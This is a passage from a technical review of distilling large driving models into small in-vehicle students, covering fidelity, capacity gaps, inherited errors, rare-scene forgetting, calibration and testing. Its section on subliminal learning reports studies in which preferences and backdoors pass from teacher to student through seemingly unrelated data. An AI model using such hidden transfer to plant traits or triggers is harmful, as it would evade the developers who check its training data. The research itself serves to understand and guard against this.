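Distance is a poor measure of agreement between trajectories. The driving-research group KE:SAI points out, in *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), that a plan that stays in the lane at a different speed can be further from the recorded path than one that swerves off the road. The same problem arises when the reference is the teacher's path. If the teacher drives at 10 m/s and the student at 9 m/s, they are 2 m apart on average over four seconds, though both may be safe. A student that drives 1.5 m to the side, with two wheels on the pavement, is closer to the teacher by this measure. It helps to report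 sideways and lengthwise differences separately, and to count how often the two models make different decisions.

Some agreement also occurs without any transfer. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two unrelated models that are right 95% and 75% of the time. They must agree on at least 70% of inputs, because both must be right on at least that many. As a control, Stanton and colleagues trained a second student in the same way from a different teacher and measured how often it agreed with the first teacher. Only agreement above the control's rate is evidence that the first student learned something particular to its own teacher.

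### Why students disagree with their teachers

Stanton and colleagues ran their experiments on image recognition, mostly on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. They often gave the student the same network structure as the teacher, so it was large enough to copy the teacher perfectly.

On handwritten digits, with a small network and plenty of images, the student nearly matched its teacher, agreeing with it on more than 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, agreement stayed below 80%, even after the researchers added artificial images. With few added images, the student was more accurate than its teacher, and it became less accurate as agreement rose. A student can only be more accurate than its teacher by disagreeing with it, so Orion-Lite must also disagree with its teacher if its lead is real.

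Students that matched their teacher more closely were also more accurate when the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, which was clearly better than a single student. But even the best of many ways to vary the training images raised students' agreement with a five-network teacher to only 86%. Students of a different teacher often agreed with the five-network teacher nearly as well as its own students did.

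The researchers considered two main explanations for the mismatch. The first is that the training images don't fully determine the teacher's behaviour, so a student can match it on all of them and still differ on other images. Using more images helped only slightly. The second, which had stronger evidence, is that training fails to find a student that matches the teacher. Many students disagreed with the teacher even on the images they had trained on. In one test with identical networks, agreement on the training images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000.

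They then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's weights. When the teacher's weights made up 25% of the mixture, the trained student still matched the teacher poorly. At 37.5%, the two agreed almost perfectly. A matching student therefore existed, but training from a random start didn't reach it. This suggests that a student made by pruning its teacher, as SIMFORGE-D1.5 was, may be more faithful than one that starts from scratch, although a heavily pruned network may no longer be close enough to the teacher to benefit.

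Later studies reached different conclusions about how much fidelity matters. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that a student's agreement with its teacher was strongly correlated with its gain from distillation, across several datasets and dataset sizes, though agreement never reached 100%. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation in language models. Part of the difference may come from how the studies measured agreement. The first compared the categories that student and teacher chose, while the second compared the wording or approximate meaning of whole answers, and two correct answers can use very different words. Driving is similar to writing an answer, since there is usually more than one good trajectory.

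### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of text and fitted a formula to the results. It predicts the student's loss $L_S$, which measures how badly it predicts the next token:

$$L_S=L_T+g(L_T,\tilde L_S)\left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

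The student's loss is the teacher's loss $L_T$ plus a gap. The part in brackets shrinks as the student gets more parameters ($N$) or trains on more tokens ($D$). The factor $g$ grows as the teacher gets better, at a rate that depends on how the teacher's loss compares with $\tilde L_S$, the loss the student would reach by ordinary training. The remaining letters are fitted constants. The predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses.

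A better teacher has a lower loss, but the gap between its loss and the student's is larger. Suppose the teacher's loss falls from 2.4 to 2.2 while the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.35. The student's loss then rises from 2.50 to 2.55, an effect called the capacity gap. In all of the experiments, the divergence between student and teacher also grew as the teacher improved, even where the student still benefited.

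The teacher's size mattered only through its effect on the teacher's loss. A large, briefly trained teacher and a small, thoroughly trained one with the same loss produced equally good students. The formula predicts that no student will beat its teacher, but some did.

An older rule of thumb, from *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023), is that the best teacher is two and a half times the student's size. For the 2-billion-parameter language model in Alpamayo 2 Edge, that would be 5 billion parameters, while Super has 34 billion. The rule comes from a particular set of language models, so it isn't enough to conclude that Super is too large. But driving models do seem to have the same problem with teachers that are too large, since Lian and colleagues' smallest student reasoned worse with a larger teacher.

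Busbridge and colleagues also compared distillation with ordinary training:

- With enough data and computing time, ordinary training always catches up, and it does so sooner for small students.
- If the developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training makes better use of the same computing budget.
- If the teacher already exists, or serves several students, distillation is more efficient up to a limit that rises with the student's size.

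A carmaker that uses one teacher to train students for six vehicle computers is well placed to benefit from distillation. However, its students are small and its recordings plentiful, and ordinary training catches up with distillation soonest under those conditions. The comparison also assumes that student and teacher learn from the same kind of fixed text. A driving teacher can provide information that no number of recordings contains, such as the right action after the student has drifted towards the kerb.

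### Does the teacher have to be large?

In the Waymo talk *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, Vanhoucke says that driving performance rises with model size, training data and the computation a model uses while it runs. This is a good reason to build a large teacher, but it doesn't show how well a small network can do without one.

KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that a camera-only model with 68 million parameters outperformed Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, which are about 150 times larger, in AlpaSim. KE:SAI's model learned by imitating human drivers, without a teacher model for driving, and trained in less than a day on eight H100 processors. It used about 1,800 hours of public data, while Alpamayo 1 used 80,000 hours of NVIDIA's own data.

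KE:SAI attributes much of its success to the order of training. A network that receives the car's speed can reach a low error by predicting that the speed will stay the same, but it then brakes too late. It can also steer straight for the points along its route, like the student in *LEAD*. KE:SAI therefore trained the network first to interpret images, then to drive with the speed as an extra input, and finally to use route points. It left the route points out of 75% of the examples.

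The result shows that a small network with good training can do well in closed-loop simulation without a large teacher. The comparison is between a small model and two large ones that differ from it in data, inputs and training method and don't have to run in a car. It includes no distilled student, so it doesn't show that distillation is useless.

The test may also suit the small model, whose training data included seven hours of AlpaSim's own training scenes. AlpaSim also doesn't test whether a model can explain a scene or answer questions, which is where size helped the Alpamayo models most. The scoring has changed too. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), the page of a competition that KE:SAI co-organises, announced on 22 October that a corrected version no longer counted some false failures for leaving the permitted corridor, so scores from before and after that date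 may not be comparable.

A controlled experiment would settle whether the teacher helps. The developer would train KE:SAI's network several times from different random starts, always on the same recorded trajectories, and in half the runs would add a large teacher's trajectories for the same clips. Both groups would get the same computing budget and equally careful tuning, then drive the same unseen scenes in a closed loop.

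A fair test would give the students trained without a teacher extra computing time equal to the time the teacher spends labelling, which they could use to train longer, for example. SIMFORGE-AI measured 1.7 s per trajectory for Alpamayo 1.5 on an A100. At one trajectory for every second of driving, labelling 1,800 hours would take about 3,000 processor-hours, or 16 days on eight A100s, which is far longer than KE:SAI's entire training run. If the students with a teacher still did better, the reason might be the 80,000 hours of driving the teacher learned from and not its size. Adding a third group, taught by a small model that had learned from the same 80,000 hours, would help distinguish the effect of the data from that of the teacher's size.

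The closest published experiment is in *DriveZero*, where a teacher's trajectories beat human ones only when the teacher's trajectories covered several destinations. The teacher was tiny, but it was useful because it had exact information about the scene and could demonstrate other routes, neither of which requires a large network.

### Errors that pass from teacher to student

Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *RSKD* that ordinary distillation can amplify the teacher model's mistakes because it treats every word alike. If the teacher assigns high probability to "left" for a cyclist who is on the right, the student learns "left" as firmly as any correct word.

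Their method uses the teacher's signal selectively:

1. The teacher marks the phrases in the correct answer that matter for driving, such as road users, positions and required actions.
2. A small language model compares each of these phrases with what the teacher itself would have written there. Agreement scores 1, and a clear contradiction, such as left for right or moving for stopped, scores 0.
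3. At a score of 1, the teacher's probabilities and the correct answer both get a weight of 2. At 0, the teacher's weight drops to 0 and the weight of the correct answer rises to 4. All other words keep a weight of 1 for both.

They tested a 4-billion-parameter student of a 30-billion-parameter teacher on three sets of questions about driving scenes:

| | DrivingVQA | LingoQA | MapLMv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
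| Teacher | 49.81 | 0.642 | 79.00 |
| Student, correct answers only | 14.06 | 0.631 | 81.85 |
| Student, uniform distillation | 16.34 | 0.640 | 81.08 |
| Student, RSKD | 16.60 | 0.672 | 81.82 |

On MapLMv2, where the teacher was weaker than a student trained on correct answers, uniform distillation lowered the student's score by 0.8 points and the selective method restored it. The drop is consistent with the student inheriting the teacher's errors, but it is small. The evidence that the check itself helps is also weak. In a smaller experiment on LingoQA, the full method scored 0.480, compared with 0.475 without the check. On DrivingVQA, the student was far below its teacher with every method, so most of the teacher's ability there did not transfer.

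The method needs a correct answer for every example, so it can't protect a student that learns from unannotated footage, where a teacher is most useful. Xie and colleagues tested question answering, not driving. Da Col and colleagues have shown that a student can pick up a driving fault from its teacher. The student of a jerky teacher also drove jerkily, though they showed this only in simulation with exact positions.

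A direct test of how closely a student matches its teacher would be to count how often it repeats the teacher's mistakes. Suppose the teacher misjudges 200 of 1,000 scenes, and the student makes the same mistake in 120 of them. If an identical model trained without the teacher makes the same mistake in 90, then about 90 of the student's 120 errors are due to the difficulty of the scenes, and only about 30 are due to the teacher.

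### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Removing a teacher's visible mistakes from the training data may not be enough. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait of its teacher from data that seem unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original experiment, in which the researchers told a language model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only the numbers from its output and trained a second copy of the model on them. After training, the copy named cats more often when asked for its favourite animal.

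The usual explanation depends on a shared starting point. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that both models start from, $\varepsilon\Delta$ the change that gave the teacher its trait, and $\delta$ a small change during the student's training. The squared distance between the student's and the teacher's weights then changes by

$$\lVert\delta\rVert^2-2\varepsilon\,\delta\cdot\Delta$$

If $\delta$ is small and points even partly in the direction of $\Delta$, this is negative. The student moves towards the teacher as a whole, and so towards the trait, whatever the training data are about.

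Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, showed that the effect also occurs in models that process images, which vision-language-action models build on. They trained a teacher to prefer pictures of pandas, then had it count coloured shapes and write numbers from a range that depended on the count. A student trained on 8,000 of these answers chose the panda from six animals 40.4% of the time, compared with 30.5% for a control student whose teacher had no preference. With 512 answers, the difference was only 3.2 percentage points. Other animals and models showed weaker effects, and most of the results for facial features could be due to chance.

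*Beyond Owls* (2026) found that learned skills and backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger) can pass in this way, as well as simple preferences. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), a student trained only on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats made an image generator draw cats more often.

The effect has strong limits, however. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether three animal preferences would pass between two unrelated model families, OLMo and Qwen, and none did. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights. It occurred only with LoRA, a method that uses less computing power because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Hatami and colleagues also used LoRA. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves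 in 50% of its answers when the prompt began with the same standard instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them.

Nobody appears to have shown subliminal learning in a driving model. Many vehicle students have a different structure from their teachers, so they lack the shared starting point. SIMFORGE-D1.5 has it because it is a reduced copy of Alpamayo 1.5. This closeness may help such a student match its teacher, but it could also pass on unwanted habits. For example, if a teacher passes cyclists too closely, a developer might remove every clip with a cyclist from the teacher's labels. If the student is a reduced copy, it would still be wise to test the finished model around cyclists.

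### Does the student know when it is unsure?

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. If a student reports a 95% chance that its path is clear in 100 scenes, the path should be clear in about 95 of them. The usual measure, the expected calibration error, sorts the predictions into groups $b$ of similar confidence and averages the mismatch:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\left|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\right|$$

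Here $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions fall in group $b$. Their average confidence is $\text{conf}_b$, and $\text{acc}_b$ is the share that were right. If the path was clear in only 80 of the 100 scenes, that group has an error of 15 points.

Stanton and colleagues found a reliable benefit from fidelity only in calibration. Among students of ensembles, the one that agreed most with its teacher was always the best calibrated, though not always the most accurate. This makes sense because soft targets include the teacher's uncertainty, which a student is not given if it copies only one trajectory per clip.

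A student that is well calibrated on its training data can be poorly calibrated on a new road. Suppose the teacher can distinguish a plastic bag from a stone at 80 m and the student can't. The teacher assigns "bag" a probability of 98% for bags and 2% for stones. If 90% of such objects in the training data are bags, the student learns to assign "bag" about 88% for all of them, which is close to the true share. Below a crumbling cliff, where only half of the objects are bags, it still assigns 88%.

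A calibrated student's confidence may also fail to identify dangerous scenes. If the student passes 90 of 100 scenes and reports 90% confidence in every one, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence is the same for the ten failures as for the passes. Driving students do seem to evaluate their own plans poorly. For instance, Rao and colleagues' planner often did not select its best proposal.

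To test this, a developer can rank the scenes by the student's confidence. If all ten failures are among the 15 least confident scenes, the car could slow down in those 15 and drive normally in the other 85. If the failures are spread evenly through the ranking, low confidence is useless as a warning.

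## Why rare dangerous situations are easily lost

If a teacher model steered around a mattress that had fallen off a lorry and its student drove into the mattress, the student's average scores would hardly change. Training works by lowering the average error, so it would do little to correct the mistake.

### A large error in a small average

If the student's trajectory is 10 m off on one frame in 100,000, this adds 0.0001 m to its average error. Reducing the error on every ordinary frame by a millimetre lowers the average ten times as much as correcting the rare mistake completely. If the developer increases the share of such frames in the training data to 1%, the same mistake adds 0.1 m, about the difference in open-loop error between Orion-Lite and its teacher.

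Squaring the errors gives large ones more weight, but the rare frame still adds only 0.001 m² to the average loss. If the ordinary frames are each off by half a metre, they add 0.25 m², or 250 times as much.

A situation that takes up one frame in 100,000 isn't especially rare. At ten frames a second, that is a three-second emergency every 83 hours of driving. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) searched Waymo's driving logs for unusual and difficult situations of all kinds and found that they made up about 0.03% of the distance driven. Any single kind, such as a cyclist falling in front of the car, is much rarer.

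### A small model gives up what it seldom uses

A large teacher can learn both ordinary driving and rare emergencies, but a small student may not have the capacity for both. Suppose part of the student's network could reduce the error either by 1 cm in ordinary scenes or by 5 m in one kind of emergency. If the emergency makes up 0.1% of the training data, the first use lowers the average error by about 1 cm and the second by only 0.5 cm, so training favours ordinary scenes. If the emergency makes up 1%, the second use lowers the average by 5 cm, so training favours the emergency.

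In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) showed that language models can switch abruptly in this way. They mixed 320,000 invented biographies into ordinary web text and tested whether the models could recall details such as a person's birth date. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25% of the text or less, and began to improve only above 30%. Longer training didn't help. At 20%, the model still recalled almost nothing after training on each biography about 3,000 times. With the share held constant, models suddenly learned most of the biographies once they passed a certain size.

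The thresholds don't carry over to driving. A student may need far fewer examples to learn to brake for a child, because this has much in common with braking for an adult, whereas nobody can work out one invented birth date from another. But Gu, Lyu and colleagues found a similar jump when the models had to learn to calculate the slope of a line, which is a general skill. A developer who adds a few more rare scenes may therefore see no improvement at first, and a data mixture that works for the teacher may be wrong for the student.

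### The teacher may be wrong or unsure

Large models do better than small ones on unusual scenes but still handle them poorly. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) compared published driving models on a set of rare scenes. Models that can reason in text, including Alpamayo, did better than conventional planners, but most models still averaged between 3 and 5, the benchmark's scores for plans that ignore the route instruction or go at the wrong speed. A student that copied such a teacher perfectly would also have these faults.

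A teacher can also be unsure. *SiNGER* (2025), a study of image recognition, found that the teacher's uncertainty rose most on rare species of plants and animals, and that the student inherited it. Distillation helped less on these species than on others, and sometimes left the student less accurate than a small network trained without a teacher. In driving, a teacher that is unsure whether to brake hard or carry on gives its student an unclear target in a situation where a delayed response is dangerous.

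*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) counted such inherited errors in particle physics, where networks classify sprays of particles. In all 30 teacher-student pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same network trained without a teacher. But distillation removed many more mistakes than it added, so a developer who checked only the total number of mistakes would have seen a clear success.

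### The distillation data may not contain the scene

A teacher model may have learned from text and pictures on the web that a burning car is dangerous. Distillation can transfer this to the student only through the clips that the developer runs the teacher on. If none of them contains a fire, the student gets no training target for that situation.

Some knowledge carries over from related scenes. In the digit experiment by Hinton and colleagues, the student recognised most threes after a small correction, though its training had included none. But threes share curves with twos and eights, and a student may have no comparable examples to learn about fire from.

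The paper on *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), a driving model built on a general vision-language model, argues that no driving dataset can cover every rare situation, so the car has to rely partly on general knowledge. Training on driving can erase that knowledge. The developers therefore mixed general pictures and questions into the training data, which leaves less training time for driving.

### What compressed networks forget

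Image recognition research has measured these losses more thoroughly than driving research has. In an early study, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues pruned and quantised networks that sorted photos into 1,000 categories. They trained 30 networks for each level of pruning and looked for categories whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average.

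| | Overall accuracy | Categories with a significant change of their own |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 76.68% | |
| 16-bit numbers | 76.65% | 58 |
| 8-bit numbers | 76.46% | 119 |
| Half the weights removed | 75.87% | 170 |
| 90% of the weights removed | 72.60% | 637 |

The significance test gives a false alarm in about one category in twenty, so chance alone would produce around 50 false alarms across the 1,000 categories. The 16-bit result therefore indicates almost no effect, but the 8-bit result indicates a larger one, even though overall accuracy fell by only 0.22 points. Pruning improved some categories relative to the average and harmed others, and the losses were much larger than the gains.

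Hooker and colleagues also identified the photos on which the pruned and unpruned networks usually gave different answers. Even the unpruned networks got only 40% of these right, compared with 77% of all photos. In a study, 85 people judged that 44% of these photos required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab. They also judged that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, so some of the answers lost in pruning were never correct.

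Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) separate rarity from other kinds of difficulty in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*. They pruned networks that diagnose conditions from images of chest X-rays and skin lesions. In the X-ray data, the most common label had 44,625 training images and the rarest had 88. They tested two kinds of network, four pruning methods and 20 levels of pruning, with three random starts each. With every method, accuracy generally fell earlier and further for rare conditions than for common ones. They suggest that a network stores common conditions in several overlapping ways, so it can lose some of its weights without harm, while a rare condition may depend on only a few weights.

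Unlike a pruned network, which loses something it had learned, a distilled student may never have learned it. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) tested distillation directly in *Teacher's pet* by comparing students with the same networks trained without a teacher, using the same 1,000 categories as Hooker and colleagues. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Student | Teacher | Ten worst categories | All categories |
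|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 18 layers | −3.80 | −0.13 |
| 18 layers | 34 layers | −3.60 | +0.15 |
| 18 layers | 50 layers | −1.00 | −0.09 |
| 34 layers | 34 layers | −2.60 | +0.42 |
| 34 layers | 50 layers | −2.05 | +0.39 |
| 50 layers | 50 layers | −0.43 | +0.39 |

The usual test set has 50 photos per category, so a loss of 2.6 points over ten categories is about 13 photos. That is little evidence on its own, but the worst categories lost accuracy in all six pairs.

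Rarity explains only part of the harm. On a smaller set of photos with 100 equally common categories, distillation improved even the worst category, by 3.3 points. When the researchers made some categories up to 100 times rarer than others, the worst category lost 1.5 points. But in a similar imbalanced set with only ten categories, the worst category gained 4.4 points. Lukasik and colleagues trace the losses to categories in which the teacher was confidently wrong. A teacher is more likely to be confidently wrong about a category when it has seen few examples of it, but this does not always happen.

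The choice of temperature also affects how closely the student's strengths and weaknesses match the teacher's. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, compared the accuracy of teacher and student in each of 1,000 categories, allowing for the difference in their overall accuracy. With one pair of networks, 397 categories differed significantly at a temperature of 2, but 206 did at a temperature of 5. The student's overall accuracy rose only from 78.8% to 79.5%, so a developer who chose the temperature by that measure would hardly notice the improvement in individual categories.

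### Tests on rare driving scenes

Nobody appears to have compared a teacher and its student at scale on rare, safety-critical driving scenes, either by scenario type or by rare object type. Hegde and colleagues report 44% lower error in unusual scenes, but they measure this against the same planner without distillation, so it doesn't show how much of the teacher's ability the student kept.

A larger comparison could use WOD-E2E, which contains 4,021 real driving segments of 20 seconds each, sorted into 11 types that include roadworks, debris, cyclists and emergency vehicles. Because a recorded path is only one reasonable response, human raters scored three different trajectories per scene from 0 to 10. They deducted two points for each fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency.

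A model's plan receives the rating of a trajectory it stays close to. At 40 km/h or more, the plan must be within 1 m sideways and 4 m lengthwise of that trajectory after three seconds, and within wider limits after five. Outside these limits the score falls steeply. At the three-second mark, a plan that is 3 m too far along the best path still scores 10, while one that is 1.5 m too far to the side scores 3.2. Ordinary distance error would rank the second plan higher. Among 19 models, Xu, Lin and colleagues found only a mild relationship between distance error and rater score.

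Model size does not clearly determine the result. A light planner without a language model scored 7.54, and AutoVLA, which reasons in text, scored 7.56. Poutine, which also reasons in text, had the best score in the comparison at 7.99. *Qwen-Drive-1.0*, which has a 4-billion-parameter language model and learned without a driving teacher, scored 7.91. The models trained on different data, so these scores are weak evidence about the effect of size alone.

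Rare failures can have little effect on the average score, even on a test made up of rare scenes. A scene's score can't fall below 4, however dangerous the plan. If a model would hit someone in 1% of the scenes and plans perfectly in the others, its average is only 0.06 points below a perfect score.

*Outcome-Guided Distillation* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. Its teacher, a vision-language model with 78 billion parameters, first explains what the car should do, then revises its explanation using a description of what the recorded driver did. An 8-billion-parameter student learns to write the revised explanation without information about the future, and a separate 1-billion-parameter model converts the text and images into a trajectory. The table gives the results on WOD-E2E.

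| | Teacher, shown the future | Same large model, not shown the future | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater score | 7.64 | 6.54 | 7.24 |
| Average position error | 3.20 m | 3.29 m | 3.23 m |
| Error over 3 s | 2.94 m | 2.60 m | 2.73 m |
| Error over 5 s | 3.45 m | 3.98 m | 3.74 m |

The student's average position error is only 1% above its teacher's, but its rater score is 0.4 points lower. Its plans could be slightly worse everywhere, or they could match the teacher's in 93% of scenes and drop from a score of 10 to 4 in the other 7%. Dong and colleagues don't report results by scenario, so we can't tell which is true.

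The teacher's lead may also come entirely from having seen what happens next. Without that information, the large model scores below the student, though it wasn't trained on the revised explanations. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the student lost any ability to handle rare scenes. The student is also too slow to drive a car. It takes 68 ms per token on two workstation cards, so a 100-token explanation takes almost seven seconds.

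When the trajectory model's image encoder was also trained on driving instead of being left frozen, the rater score fell from 7.24 to 6.55, which supports the concern about erasing general knowledge. In the Orion-Lite experiments, however, training a general-purpose encoder on driving greatly improved the score, possibly because Orion-Lite drives in a simulator, where the images differ from the encoder's original training data and the test scenes resemble the driving scenes used in training.

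### Students that keep their emergency braking

Some results do suggest that students keep their skills in dangerous situations. Orion-Lite succeeded in 78.3% of the emergency-braking routes on Bench2Drive, the same as its teacher, and did better than its teacher at giving way. Its developers, Gu and colleagues, also list results for the older planner TCP-traj, where learning from an expert's features raised success at emergency braking from 40.0% to 51.7% but lowered it at giving way from 50% to 40%.

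These figures come from few routes. Bench2Drive has 220 routes, five for each of its 44 scenarios. The scores for giving way probably come from only ten routes, and those for emergency braking are consistent with about 60. With 60 routes and a success rate of 78%, chance could easily move the result ten points up or down, so the equal scores do not rule out a real difference between student and teacher.

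The scenarios are also staged. Each training clip is built around one of them, such as a car cutting in, so each scenario appears about 23 times in 1,000 clips. Emergencies are therefore as common in training as any other scenario, and training strongly pushes the student to use capacity on them. The benchmark shows that a small model can learn to brake in an emergency, but not that it will learn to do so when emergencies make up one frame in 100,000.

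A developer could test whether a student needs many examples of a particular emergency by removing all but one or two clips of it before distillation, while keeping all the clips of ordinary driving. If the student still braked as reliably as its teacher in that emergency, the teacher would have transferred the skill through clips of other situations. Repeating the experiment with students of several sizes would show whether smaller ones need more examples.

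### Finding more rare scenes

The most direct remedy is to collect more of the missing scenes, but this requires a lot of driving. In one search, Waymo's software went through 6.39 million miles of logs and found 6,888 miles that met its criteria for unusual scenes. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or some 2,000 miles.

The software can find only situations that match its preset criteria. These criteria rely on labels for road users, lanes and predicted movements, so an object that the labelling software misses may not trigger any of them. Waymo's researchers therefore also used the language model Gemini to search for particular unusual objects. Waymo also uses a model called the Critic to find poor driving in its logs, and generates better behaviour for training from those events.

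Developers could adapt the method Hooker and colleagues used on photos to find rare situations with less human review. They would run the teacher and student on unlabelled recordings and send people only the clips on which the two models disagree most. This needs no list of rare events, but it misses every scene that both models get wrong in the same way, and running the teacher on millions of hours of recordings takes a lot of computing.

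### Giving rare scenes more weight

The developer has to show a scene about a thousand times as often to raise it from one frame in 100,000 to 1% of training frames. If there are only a few recordings of the scene, the student may memorise those streets instead of learning what to do. Any error in its labels is also repeated that much more often.

Weighting hazards heavily in training can also make the car brake when there is no hazard. Suppose a dark shape on the road is 1,000 times as likely to appear when there is a real hazard as when there isn't. If hazards occur on one frame in 100,000, the shape means a hazard only about 1% of the time. A student trained with hazards on 1% of frames would output a probability of 91%. The developer can correct for the known change in frequency, as Hinton and colleagues corrected their student's bias against threes, though some extra caution may be worth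 keeping.

Weighting can also apply to the options within a scene. *Distilling Balanced Knowledge from a Biased Teacher* (2025) starts from the fact that forward KL splits into two parts when the options fall into groups $g$, such as common and rare ones:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_g p_g\log\frac{p_g}{q_g}+\sum_g p_g\,D\big(p(\cdot\mid g)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid g)\big)$$

Here $p_g$ and $q_g$ are the total probabilities that the teacher and student give to group $g$. The first part compares these totals, and the second compares the options within each group, weighted by $p_g$. If the teacher gives emergency manoeuvres a total probability of 2%, a mistake about which of them is best counts one-fiftieth as much as it would if the teacher were sure that an emergency manoeuvre was needed. The method rebalances the first part and changes the weights in the second. It improved accuracy on rare categories and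 overall, but only in image recognition.

If a student model is too small to learn every rare scene, training it on fewer of them may work better. Gu, Lyu and colleagues got their models to memorize more biographies by randomly removing some from the training data, so that each remaining one appeared more often. A developer who did the same with driving scenes would have to decide which emergencies the student should not learn.

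### Simulating variants

A developer with one recording of a mattress on the road can simulate the same hazard at night, in rain or in a different lane. *HelloWorld* (2026), a model that generates driving video for seven cameras, can change the lighting in a recorded scene and produce unusual traffic situations from a written description. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* recommends simulations in which other traffic reacts to the car, for example when a vehicle cuts across three motorway lanes.

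Generated scenes need a correct response as well as realistic images. If the teacher provides that response, the student learns the teacher's mistakes in thousands of variants. The generator may also be poor at producing rare situations, because it learned from recordings that seldom contain them. *HelloWorld* distilled its generator to make it faster, cutting the number of steps from 20 to 4, so a student could end up learning about rare scenes from a model that was itself distilled.

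Training on a larger number of unusual scenes can somewhat reduce a student's performance in ordinary ones. DriveZero's extra simulated scenes, for example, improved its student's performance from displaced positions but slightly lowered its score from recorded ones.

### Correcting the teacher

Where the teacher is unreliable, the student can rely more on recorded or annotated answers. Lukasik and colleagues give each category $c$ its own balance:

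$$L_c=(1-\alpha_c)\,L_{\text{ground truth}}+\alpha_c\,L_{\text{teacher}}$$

The weight $\alpha_c$ is lower for categories that the teacher predicts poorly on examples it was not trained on. In many of the paper's image tests, this kept most of the average gain from distillation and improved results in the worst categories. For driving, a developer could use types of scene as categories, but would need enough examples of each to measure the teacher's errors and still have some left for training.

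A recording can also be an unreliable reference in an emergency, because the driver may have reacted late or swerved the wrong way. WOD-E2E addresses this by including ratings of alternative trajectories, which takes a lot of human work. For every scene, people find the moment when the danger becomes visible, choose three trajectories from up to a dozen candidates, and grade each on five criteria. The rater score can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. Poutine, the best model in that comparison, used it this way and gained more from this step than AutoVLA, which used the distance error.

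### Keeping a large model for unusual scenes

Some rare knowledge may not fit into a fast student at all. A developer can run a slower model alongside it in the car, as Waymo does with its vision-language model. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle next to a clear lane. The faster part of the system may treat the road as passable, but the language model can signal that the car should take another route or turn round. Waymo says that language models are too slow and too weak at spatial reasoning to control the car directly, so they only provide hints.

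This works if the car has time to wait for the large model's hint. If a car travelling at 100 km/h can see a fire from 300 m away and the large model takes five seconds, the car still has about 160 m left and needs only 77 m to stop with moderate braking (5 m/s²). If a mattress falls off a lorry 40 m ahead, the car reaches that point in 1.4 seconds, before the hint arrives.

Running the large model all the time takes memory and power from everything else on the vehicle's computer, but running it only when needed requires something to recognise unusual scenes, and the student may be bad at this. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) tested whether small models that classify internet traffic inherit their teacher's ability to detect unfamiliar inputs. How much they inherited depended on the distillation temperature,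 and at the temperature chosen for accuracy, the student inherited none of the signal particular to its teacher. If driving models behave the same way, tuning a student for average performance could remove the signal needed to trigger the larger model.

The slower model in the car is probably also a distilled student, since Waymo's teachers are too big for its vehicles. If so, what the teacher learned about burning cars could be lost in that distillation too.

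## Testing a student before release

Developers usually test a student in stages, starting with recordings, then simulators, closed courses and public roads. Each stage is slower and more expensive than the one before, so it covers fewer situations. NVIDIA lists validation on the target hardware as a step in deploying a reasoning model in a vehicle. Developers should test the quantised and converted version that will run in the car, because conversion alone can change the trajectory.

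### Comparing trajectories on recordings

An open-loop test needs no simulator. The developer can run the student on millions of recorded frames and compare its trajectories with the teacher's stored ones. This quickly catches serious faults, such as a number format that corrupts the network's output, and finds the clips where the two models differ most.

Average distance from a recorded drive is a poor way to decide which model drives better. KE:SAI gives the example of a drive recorded at 100 km/h. A plan that follows the same path at 70 km/h is 18.75 m from the recording on average, while a plan that swerves 1.8 m to the right and off the road is only 0.90 m away.

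A model that does better than another in an open-loop test can do worse in a closed-loop one. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* tests two of NVIDIA's models both ways. In the open-loop test, Alpamayo 1.5's trajectories over five seconds were on average 1.06 m from the recorded ones, compared with 1.22 m for the older Alpamayo R1. In the closed-loop test, run in the AlpaSim simulator, Alpamayo R1 drove further per at-fault event, scoring 0.58 against 0.45.

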